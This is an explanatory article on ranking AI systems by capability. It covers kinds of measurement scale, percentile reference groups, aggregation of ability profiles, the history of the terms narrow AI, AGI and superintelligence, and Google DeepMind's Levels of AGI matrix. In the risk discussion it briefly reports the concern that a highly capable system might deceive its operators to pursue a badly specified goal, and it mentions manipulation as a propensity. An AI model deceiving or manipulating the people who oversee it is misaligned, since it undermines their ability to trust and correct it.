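# Capability ladders for AI: ranking systems from narrow to superhuman

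## What a capability ladder is and what a ranking can say

A capability ladder sorts artificial intelligence (AI) systems into ranked levels according to what they can do. A system on a higher level counts as more capable than one on a lower level.

Ladders differ in what they rank. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out six levels of performance relative to people, from "No AI" to "Superhuman". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) To reach a level in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a system must pass a threshold in every family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and tool use. A ladder in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) ranks AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, by generality, the range of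 tasks they can handle.

One reason to build a ladder is to compare systems. Developers test their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, but two developers may report results on different benchmarks. Shared levels give them a common vocabulary. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe the confusion that arises when a field lacks one. A program that calls tools, one that pursues a goal over many steps and one that adapts over time may all be called "agents", though each needs different tests. Levels also help people track progress, and Morris and colleagues took the levels of driving automation as their precedent for this use. Finally, a level can trigger a decision. Morris and colleagues meant each of their levels to come with its own tests, list of risks and advice on how people should work with the system. Perrier (2025), in *Towards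 Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that governments could base licensing thresholds on validated measures of AI, much as other industries do with safety standards.

How much a level can support in such a decision depends on what kind of measurement it is.

### Four kinds of scale

The usual vocabulary for kinds of measurement comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation, such as the loudness of a tone. Its members still disagreed in 1940, mainly about what "measurement" meant. Stevens's reply, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), defined measurement very broadly as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different kinds of scale. Stevens classified them by how much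 the numbers can change while the scale still serves its purpose, and the numbers carry more information when fewer changes are possible.

| Scale | Everyday example | Harmless changes to the numbers | What the numbers permit one to state | AI example from Perrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Football shirt numbers | Any swap of labels | These two are the same, or different | Type of model architecture |
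| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | This one is higher than that one | Place on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | This gap equals that gap | A hypothetical ability score from a statistical model of test answers |
| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | This is twice that | Training time or energy use |

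Each row also permits the statements in the rows above it. Temperature shows how the test works. Ten, twenty and thirty degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The two steps between them are equal on both scales (10 degrees each in Celsius, 18 in Fahrenheit), so their equality does not depend on the choice of scale. But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is not twice 50, so calling 20°C "twice as warm" as 10°C reflects only where the Celsius scale puts its zero.

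A capability ladder is an ordinal scale. It ranks level 4 above level 3 and level 3 above level 2, but it doesn't measure the distances between them. The step from 3 to 4 could be many times larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 3.

This matters when people do arithmetic with levels. Suppose one system is at level 1 in mathematics and level 4 in writing, and another is at level 2 in both. Their averages are 2.5 and 2, which puts the first system ahead. If the four levels are renumbered as 1, 8, 9 and 10, their order stays the same, so the new numbers are as good as the old ones. But the averages become 5.5 and 8, which puts the second system ahead.

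Psychologists took such averages constantly, often with fruitful results, and Stevens thought that banning them would probably serve no good purpose. But he warned that an average goes wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Some statisticians reject the typology as a guide to method. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that its current users have not dealt with the classical criticisms and ignore several decades of work on data analysis. The renumbering example holds whether or not one accepts the typology. Anyone who averages levels assumes something about the distances between them, and the ladder does not specify those distances.

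Some AI tests are designed to give more than a ranking. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) builds pattern-finding problems and measures their difficulty in bits. He treats this measure as a ratio scale, with each extra bit doubling an upper bound on the search a solver needs.

### Percentiles and reference groups

Many ladders tie their levels to human performance, often by percentile. A score's percentile rank is the percentage of people in a reference group who scored at or below it. The same score can have very different percentile ranks in different reference groups.

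The SAT, a test for admission to American universities, has two official sets of percentile ranks. In College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles*, a total score of 1290 is at the 90th percentile of all US students in the last two years of high school, but at the 84th among recent graduates who took the test.

The gap can be far wider for a more specialised skill. Suppose a woman who has taught herself some programming takes a programming test. Her score puts her at the 90th percentile of all adults, since most adults have never written a program, but the same score puts her at only the 40th percentile of professional programmers.

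The level of an AI system with her score would depend on the reference group. Morris and colleagues require the 50th percentile for their "Competent" level and the 90th for "Expert", so the system would be an Expert at programming if compared with all adults but would fall short of Competent if compared with professionals. They instead compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing counts only adults who are literate and fluent in English. For programming, someone must still decide how much an adult needs to know to count as skilled, and that choice could move the system up or down a level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that this ladder's mapping from percentiles to levels needs further specification.

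Other schemes compare AI with different groups of people, so "human level" has no fixed meaning unless the group is specified. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to use the whole world's population. They object that AI researchers tend to compare systems with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, and then report the result as "human level".

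Percentiles share the limits of other ordinal measures. On the national SAT figures, a student needs 50 more points to go from the 50th percentile to the 60th (1010 to 1060) and 160 more to go from the 90th to the 99th (1290 to 1450). Every score from 1520 to 1600 has the same national rank, "99+", so the ranks don't distinguish between students in that range.

### Profiles, dominance and aggregation

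A percentile on one test reflects one ability or one mixture of abilities. A capability profile lists a system's scores on several abilities separately. For example, profiles of two invented systems, Ash and Birch, could give the percentage of test tasks each solves in mathematics and in translation.

| System | Mathematics | Translation | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 70 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
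| Birch | 50 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| Birch after retraining | 50 | 90 | 70 | 50 |

At first Ash is better than Birch at both mathematics and translation. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one, so Ash dominates Birch. As long as a higher score never counts against a system, no way of combining the two scores can put Birch ahead, so nobody has to decide whether mathematics matters more than translation.

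Then Birch's developers retrain it, and its translation score rises to 90. Ash is still better at mathematics, but Birch is now better at translation, so neither dominates the other. To rank them, someone must choose an aggregation rule, which turns many scores into one score or level. The mean puts Birch first, by 70 to 65. The minimum, which judges a system by its weakest ability, puts Ash first, by 60 to 50. In a weighted mean where mathematics has weight *w* and translation has weight 1 − *w*, Ash scores 60 + 10*w* and Birch scores 90 − 40*w*, so Ash leads when *w* is above 0.6 and Birch leads when it is below. The test results can't determine the right value of *w*, which depends on what the ranking is for.

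Any ladder that covers several abilities needs such a rule. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* uses a strict one that is close to taking the minimum score. A system must pass the threshold in every family of abilities, and its worst result within each family is the one that counts. With a threshold of 60 in both subjects, Ash would pass and the retrained Birch would fail. Morris and colleagues require a given performance on "most" cognitive tasks, which allows some weak spots. *A Definition of AGI* combines ten cognitive domains into a single percentage, which is 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57% for its successor, GPT-5. Burnell and colleagues report ten abilities separately, giving the share of people that the system outperforms on each. They still have to combine results within each ability, because each is measured by several tests, and they note that there are many ways to do this.

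More generally, Perrier argues that if systems excel at some tasks and lag at others, "at least as capable as" may be an incomplete ordering, which leaves some pairs of systems unranked. There might then be no single line from less to more capable. That possibility is behind the debate over whether ranked levels suit very uneven systems.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do, while propensity is what it tends to do, such as take risks or answer when it does not know. Two systems on the same level of a capability ladder can behave quite differently in use because their propensities differ.

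*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has an age or gender bias. It can find the best allocation when age and gender aren't factors, but keeps producing unfair or wasteful ones when they are. A test of its planning ability alone would not explain why. A weak tendency can also limit performance. A system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks.

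In their model, more of a capability always improves the chance of success, while too much or too little of a propensity can do harm. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so a system somewhere between them makes the best choice. A higher level of a propensity, unlike a higher level of a capability, is therefore not always better.

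To test whether propensities help predict results, the researchers trained a classifier to forecast which questions each of twelve language models would answer correctly. They gave one version only the abilities each question required, and gave another the relevant propensities as well. On benchmarks not used in training, adding propensities improved the forecasts by 0.019 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On benchmarks used in training, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. These effects are small, but most of the material was exam-style questions, and the researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and in dealings with people.

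Measurement of propensities is at an earlier stage than measurement of capabilities. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released rubrics and test questions for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, altruism and the need for power. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that as systems become more capable, a lack of ability will less often prevent dangerous behaviour, which is a reason to expect demand for such tests to grow.

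## The division into narrow, general and superhuman AI

The simplest capability ladder has three levels. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, general AI handles many, and superhuman AI outperforms people. Different people introduced these levels for different purposes, starting with the superhuman level, although the names suggest a single progression.

### Where the terms came from

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument depends only on skill at designing machines, so a machine that far surpassed people at that might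 set off the explosion even if it was bad at other activities, such as writing novels. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. The usual term today is artificial superintelligence (ASI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) similarly defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

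Gubrud (1997) used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where he warned that new technologies could set off a runaway arms race. Human workers and soldiers limit how fast a country can arm itself, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist senseless wars. Machines that could replace them would remove that limit. Under Gubrud's definition, an advanced AGI must "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire and reason with general knowledge, and be usable in almost any industrial or military task that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as managing a mine or planning a battle.

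Gubrud doubted that AI would stop for long at the human level. A machine that reproduced human reasoning would also work without rest and calculate far faster, so it would probably surpass people straight away. He thought AI would develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". If so, there might never be a system that clearly belongs at the middle level of the ladder.

The phrase spread only after Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it a second time. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, with the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he found this title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the exchange to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues,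 who include Legg, say it took place in 2001 and that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. In August 2002, Voss (2002) was already using the term in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the book, and described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". The book came out in 2006 as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

The editors wanted a contrast with "narrow AI", a term that Goertzel (2007) believes he took from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel apply the term to programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or theorem-proving. They describe an AGI program as one that "can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains" and controls itself. This definition requires range and autonomy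 but sets no standard of performance and makes no comparison with people. Wang and Goertzel later treated the precise definition of AGI as one of the questions the field studies.

In his 2007 talk, Goertzel placed AGI between narrow AI and "totally general" intelligence, an ideal that mathematicians can define but that would need more computing power than the physical universe contains. His three classes concern the range of problems a system can solve. The familiar division replaces the third with "superhuman", which concerns how well a system solves them.

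### How broad and how good

The three-level ladder conflates a system's generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle) with its performance (how well it does them). Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but "barely articulate".

A chess engine fits both the narrow level, because it plays only one game, and the superhuman level, because it beats every human player. If every superhuman system ranked above every general one, a chess engine would rank above a system that can write letters, translate and explain tax rules. The usual solution is to reserve the top level for systems that are both general and superhuman. A system then reaches the second level by handling a wider range of tasks, and the third by performing them better than humans. A system that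 becomes superhuman without first becoming general, as chess engines did, stays on the bottom level.

Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots of 2023 matched the median skilled adult at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but not at most, including mathematics and getting facts right. Researchers disagreed about whether these chatbots were AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that they were, because they could discuss a wide range of topics and do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Morris and colleagues objected that range isn't enough if a chatbot can attempt mathematics but not do it reliably.

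The two sides could agree on all the test results and still disagree about whether a system is general, because generality depends on the standard of performance. Suppose a chatbot attempts 100 kinds of task and does 90 at least as well as an unskilled person, 20 at least as well as the median skilled adult, and none as well as the best expert. It is broad by the first standard, fairly narrow by the second, and has no range by the third. A claim that a system is general is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the standard. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI deals with this by grading performance and generality separately.

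People are the usual model of general intelligence, but their abilities are uneven too. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that much of human intelligence deals with situations that were common in our evolution, such as social life, vision and movement. Most people estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract, but do much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation. Outside their specialities, people can often still reach an answer, but slowly and with the help of mathematics or computer programs. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and his colleagues go further in a paper, arguing that human intelligence is not general at all and that AGI is therefore a flawed concept.

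That conclusion follows only if "general" means good at everything. Goertzel accepts that no real system will be general in that sense, but some are more general than others, and a person is far more general than a chess engine. In an article by Johnson for the University of California, a researcher named Chen argues that AGI should not have to know everything or solve every problem, since no individual can, and that people who demand this are confusing general intelligence with superintelligence.

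The term's link to psychology may have contributed to the confusion. Goertzel liked its connection with the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so people with a high level of ability often have a wide range of abilities too. Machines need not follow this pattern, and a chess engine's rating, for example, doesn't indicate how well it can translate.

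### Strong AI, consciousness and human-like thinking

Kurzweil used the term "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI. Goertzel and Pennachin avoided it, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair label for programs such as IBM's Deep Blue, which was strong at chess. The term also already had a different meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it in 1980 for the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and can literally understand.

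Searle rejected that thesis. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle argued that the man's answers could be perfect even though he understood none of them. The argument concerns understanding, not performance. If Searle is right, a program could do every task that people can do and still not be a mind. It would be an AGI by most definitions without being strong AI in his sense.

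Consciousness is separate from AGI for similar reasons. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that an AGI need not be conscious. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition and note that scientists have not agreed on how to detect it in a machine. If AGI required it, nobody could tell whether a system qualified. Pennachin and Goertzel, however, included "thoughts, worries, feelings" in their definition of an AGI program, and Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now use the term are really asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul.

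An AGI also need not think as people do. Gubrud's definition requires a system to rival the brain in complexity and speed but allows designs quite unlike a brain. Morris and colleagues drop the comparison with the brain. They note that modern language models perform well without learning as people do, which suggests that AGI does not require brain-like processes.

### The choices behind "human-level"

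Many definitions of AGI use human performance as their standard. "Human-level" may sound like a fixed mark, but it hides at least four choices.

The choice of comparison group affects a system's percentile on a single test. When a scheme covers many skills, its designers must also decide whether to compare the system with the same person throughout or with a different group for each skill. Suppose a system matches the median surgeon on questions about surgery, the median lawyer on law and the median translator at translation. Each result is ordinary for the profession, but hardly anyone could achieve all three, and a system that was average in every profession would have a wider range than any individual.

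Definitions of AGI also differ in which tasks they include. Legg and Goertzel popularised AGI as the ability to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, which leaves out physical work. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which may leave out some of the emotional and artistic abilities that people associate with intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which requires a robot body. Definitions also vary in whether they cover all tasks or only most, and in whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them.

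Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to take tests under the same conditions, with the same instructions and access to tools. But many AI systems come with tools built in, and the researchers recommend testing the whole system. They acknowledge the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness (the software around it), as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

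Finally, a comparison can include or ignore the time and other resources a system uses. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a programming bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Goertzel told Musser that Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, does only what he could do on his own, but faster. The two might tie with no time limit, but Astra could win easily with a tight one. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, also counts the data needed for learning, and thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first.

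Even with only two options for each of these choices, "human-level" would have sixteen possible meanings.

### Does "AGI" name a definite property?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds a formal argument on this kind of ambiguity. Majumdar calls "human-level intelligence" a "sociological comparison" and not a definition, because it comes with no standard set of people, tasks or resources. The paper instead defines AGI relative to four things: a family of tasks, a distribution *μ* that gives each task a weight, a measure of performance Π, and a budget *B* of resources such as computing power, time and tools. A system *A* must then meet nine conditions, including adapting to new tasks and judging its own chances of success accurately. The first condition, breadth, is

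Pr[Π(*τ*, *A*; *B*) ≥ *θ*] ≥ 1 − *δ*

where *τ* is a task drawn at random according to *μ*. In words, the system must score at least *θ*, within its budget, on all but a small share *δ* of the tasks, counted by weight. If *δ* is 0.05, it must pass 95% of them.

Majumdar's first theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one task distribution and not under another. Unless a system does equally well at every task, it does better at one than at another. If the pass marks are set between those two scores, the system qualifies when all the weight is on the better task and fails when all the weight is on the worse one. The system has not changed, so being an AGI cannot be a property of the system alone. Majumdar concludes that "this system is an AGI" is undefined, rather than false, unless the speaker specifies the tasks and the other terms. The same goes for predictions of when AGI will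 arrive.

The proof shows that the weights matter, but it relies on extreme cases. Nobody would call a system general because it passed a single task. Reasonable people might choose distributions that differ far less, and they might then agree on which systems are general.

Majumdar uses a second theorem to argue that even slight changes to the weights can affect whether a system qualifies. Suppose the standard is 95% and a system passes 97% of tasks. If 6% of the total weight moves to a task that it fails, its pass rate drops to about 91% (94% of 97%), and it no longer qualifies. Majumdar describes the required shift as arbitrarily small, but the proof uses a shift larger than the permitted failure rate (5% here). A system that exceeds the standard can still qualify after a smaller shift. If it passes 99% of tasks, moving 4% of the weight can lower its pass rate by at most four points, to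 95%, which still meets the standard.

Majumdar also argues that no algorithm can decide from a program's code whether the program is an AGI. The argument applies to algorithms that must be right about every possible program. Testers can still estimate how often a particular system succeeds on a chosen set of tasks by trying it on a sample of them.

The term "AGI" can still be useful even though whether a system qualifies depends on the choice of tasks and standards. "Tall" also depends on a comparison group and has no exact threshold, yet a man of 2.2 metres is tall by any ordinary standard. Similarly, a chess engine is not an AGI under any of the definitions above, and Good's ultraintelligent machine would meet almost any standard of performance.

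Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that vague terms can be useful but thinks "AGI" no longer is. In a 2026 essay she calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When every AI system was narrow, all of those ideas were far off and the term indicated a clear direction. The best systems now meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. Serious people announced its arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. Toner suggests naming specific milestones instead, such as the full automation of AI research. In an earlier essay she preferred "human-level AI" to "AGI" because it sounds vaguer.

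Still, people may be able to agree that some systems are AGI and others are not, even if they disagree about where the boundary lies. Reaching AGI may be like driving from Nevada to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. People disagree about which outlying towns belong to the Bay Area, so the driver may not be able to say exactly when they arrived, but they clearly haven't arrived while still in Nevada and clearly have by the time they reach downtown San Francisco.

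The comparison is a good defence of "AGI" as a rough description of where AI is heading, but it helps less with a law or contract that takes effect when AGI arrives. Such a document needs a definite threshold, so its drafters would have to specify the people, tasks, tools and costs that "human-level" leaves open.

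## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The Levels of AGI scheme grades AI systems separately on performance and generality, so it doesn't have to rank a chess engine and a chatbot on a single scale. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, released it in November 2023. They published it the following year as a position paper, one that argues for a view, at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper reports no experiments, and its placements of systems are the researchers' own estimates.

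### Six principles

Before building the ladder, Morris and colleagues examined nine existing definitions of AGI, including Searle's strong AI and the definition in OpenAI's charter. From their strengths and weaknesses they drew six principles for a better one:

1. Focus on what a system can do, not on how it does it.
2. Count both generality and performance.
3. Consider cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help. An AGI does not need a robot body.
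4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system qualifies if it can do the tasks, even if nobody has put it to work on them. Otherwise a law that kept a system off the market would also stop it from being an AGI.
5. Choose tasks with ecological validity, which means that they resemble things people value doing in real life. Such tasks are often open-ended and harder to score than exam questions.
6. Describe the path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

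The researchers used a table with two dimensions because they wanted to consider both generality and performance, and they defined several levels instead of a single endpoint because they were interested in the path to AGI. The other principles concern how to test a system.

### The matrix

The examples in the table are the researchers' own from 2023 and are now of historical interest.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
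|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Online crowd work, in which people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 (chatbots and language models) |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa (voice assistants); the best language models on some tasks, such as short essays | Not yet achieved |
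| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly (grammar checker); Imagen and DALL-E 2 (image generators) | Not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess); AlphaGo (the board game Go) | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold (protein structures); Stockfish (chess) | Artificial superintelligence: not yet achieved |

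Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", but Morris and colleagues renamed it "Exceptional" in September 2025, according to their note on the paper's online record. Each cell in the table combines the two ratings, so AlphaFold is a "Superhuman Narrow AI" and the ChatGPT of 2023 was an "Emerging AGI". The name "Emerging AGI" can mislead, because it describes a system that handles a wide range of tasks but performs weakly, while most people who talk about AGI arriving mean a higher level of performance.

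Below Expert AGI, the researchers expect most harm to come from what people do with the system, by accident or on purpose. An Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could displace workers in many industries. Most worries about extreme risks apply to Exceptional AGI and superintelligence, because a system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them to pursue a badly specified goal. The researchers grade autonomy on a separate six-level scale, since people can choose to give a capable system little freedom.

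### How a system gets its level

A system's level in the general column is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may do far better on some. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at only a few tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI overall. The same language models also appear in the narrow column as Competent at those few tasks.

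A single level can therefore cover a wide mix of abilities, and the researchers suggest that developers describe this mix in the documentation they publish with a model. The mix can matter for safety. The researchers give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

Anyone applying the rule must first decide which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some are compulsory, because the paper leaves these questions open. Morris and colleagues chose not to propose a benchmark because developing one is complex and they wanted people from many organisations and disciplines to take part.

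A system's level depends heavily on the share of tasks on which it must meet that level's threshold. For example, a hypothetical system tested on ten tasks might score between the 92nd and 97th percentiles of skilled adults on six of them, at the 60th percentile on two and at the 20th on the other two.

| Share of tasks required | Number of tasks required | Tasks at the 90th percentile or above | Tasks at the 50th percentile or above | Level |
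|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple majority | 6 | 6 | 8 | Expert |
| 80% | 8 | 6 | 8 | Competent |
| 90% | 9 | 6 | 8 | Emerging |

(The last row assumes that someone at the 20th percentile of skilled adults is still at least as good as an unskilled person.)

Suppose the ten results are listed from best to worst. Under the majority rule, the sixth-best result determines the system's level. Under the 80% rule it is the eighth-best, under the 90% rule the ninth-best, and under a 100% rule the worst. None of these rules averages the results, so they don't require the steps between levels to be equal. But the rating depends on only one of the ten results. Under the 80% rule, the system could become superhuman at its six best tasks and still be rated Competent.

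The paper is inconsistent about what share of tasks a system must be able to do to reach a level. The placement rule refers to "most" tasks. When discussing testing, Morris and colleagues say that a system can be assumed to have a level of generality if it passes the majority of a suitable benchmark at that level. They don't set a percentage, but they expect it to be "very high" and mention 90% as an example. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level, which, read literally, is close to a 100% rule.

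"Levels of AGI" doesn't require 100% because people are generally intelligent without being consistent across every task, and because a system with broad but imperfect abilities could still have a large impact. This is a good argument against requiring 100%, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 60% and 95%. If "very high" means 90%, the invented system is an Emerging AGI, even though it beats nine out of ten skilled adults on more than half of its tasks.

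The choice of tasks can matter as much as the share. Suppose the testers split each of the system's six best tasks into three, so that "writing", for example, becomes letters, reports and speeches, and the system does equally well on each part. The system would move up a level under both rules without any improvement in its abilities. It is now at the 90th percentile or above on 18 of the 22 tasks, or 82%, which makes it an Expert under the 80% rule. It is at the 50th percentile or above on 20 of the 22, or 91%, which makes it Competent under the 90% rule.

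Compulsory tasks could lower the system's level again. Suppose its two weakest tasks are learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Under a simple majority rule it is an Expert, but it would be only Emerging if each level also required meeting that level's threshold on these two tasks. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks, if any, should be compulsory, but they call learning new skills essential to generality, since nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. It would be odd to rate a system highly for generality if it lacked something essential to it.

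"Levels of AGI" addresses the problem of choosing tasks by proposing a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding to. It would cover social skills and creativity as well as language, mathematics and spatial reasoning, and would include open-ended tasks that people might have to judge by hand. If a system kept passing both old and new tasks, its remaining failures would be too unusual to matter much in practice.

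This would make it harder for developers to train a system for a fixed test. But testers would still have to decide whether letters, reports and speeches are one task or three. A system's level could also change as the benchmark grew, so testers would need to report the benchmark version with each rating. Morris and Legg later helped write the ten-ability framework of Burnell and colleagues, which does not assign levels.

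There is also a dispute about whether the benchmark should test dangerous abilities, such as deception or advanced biochemistry. Morris and colleagues lean towards including them, because most have good uses too, and recommend testing them in isolated conditions. They acknowledge that bad actors could use a public test of these abilities to train a more dangerous system.

### The change of comparison group

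Level 1 compares a system with an unskilled person, but every higher level compares it with skilled adults, so Level 1 covers a much wider range of ability for some tasks than for others. Most people who have never studied Finnish can't translate a Finnish newspaper, so a program that got one sentence in fifty right would reach Level 1 (Emerging) at the task. It could then improve until it was nearly as good as the median skilled translator without leaving that level. But almost every adult is skilled at recognising everyday objects, so an unskilled person is about as good at it as the median skilled adult, and the thresholds for Levels 1 and 2 are almost the same.

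Level 0 is for things that are not AI, so an AI system that does a task worse than an unskilled person has no level for that task.

There is still a good case for comparing AI with skilled adults at the higher levels. Benjamin Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists for most jobs rather than picking people at random. The people who already do a job are the natural comparison for judging whether AI can do it. A weaker standard at the lowest level is also useful, because it distinguishes a system with some ability from one with none.

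The researchers do not always follow their own rule of comparing systems with skilled adults. They rated DALL-E 2 an Expert because its images were better than most people could draw. But skilled adults in this case are presumably people who have learned to draw, and an image could be better than most people's and still be worse than the median illustrator's. The reason given therefore does not justify the rating, though DALL-E 2 may have deserved it.

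Morris and colleagues think the task may determine whether the people in the comparison should be allowed to use tools, including AI tools. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a person driving a car that has modern driver-assistance features, because that is what it would replace. This makes the result more useful for a decision about cars, but the same machine could drop a level when people get better tools.

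### Only two values for generality

The matrix has only two columns for the breadth of a system's abilities, narrow and general, although breadth is a matter of degree. It does not specify how large a "set of tasks" must be to count as a "wide range", so a system that could handle every kind of legal work but nothing else might go in either column.

The two columns also hide progress. Suppose one chatbot performs at the Competent level, matching the median skilled adult, on 10% of tasks, another does so on 45%, and both are at the Emerging level on the rest. Both are Emerging AGIs, even if a Competent AGI has to be Competent at only a majority of tasks.

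In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind treat generality as a matter of degree. They argue that reasonable forecasts of an agent's impact require more detail about how narrow or general it is. Their scale has five levels above zero.

| Level | What the agent can do | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples |
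|---|---|---|
| G.0 | Perform no task in any domain | |
| G.1 | Master one specific task, such as a single game, without transferring the skill even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a closely related set of tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Operate successfully in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
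| G.4 | Operate successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains | |
| G.5 | Do the entire range of human cognitive tasks | |

The extra levels in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale separate systems that the matrix groups together. Morris and colleagues would probably class a fully self-driving car as narrow, like AlphaGo, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Waymo's car one level above AlphaGo because driving combines several related tasks. The two scales differ more on chatbots. Morris and colleagues put the ChatGPT of 2023 in their most general column, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 two levels below the top, which leaves room to record later improvements in range.

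But the five levels have no percentile thresholds, so it isn't clear how well an agent must do to "master" a task or "operate successfully" in a domain. G.3 is also broad, covering anything from a few domains to just under half of them. And, as with tasks, someone must decide what counts as one domain. The two proposals could be combined by giving an agent a separate generality level for each performance threshold, such as G.4 at the Emerging standard and G.2 at the Expert standard.

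*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change to the matrix by adding a "Broad" column between narrow and general, for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks in several domains. The legal assistant would fit better there if its work spanned enough areas, but the extra column also creates two debatable boundaries instead of one.

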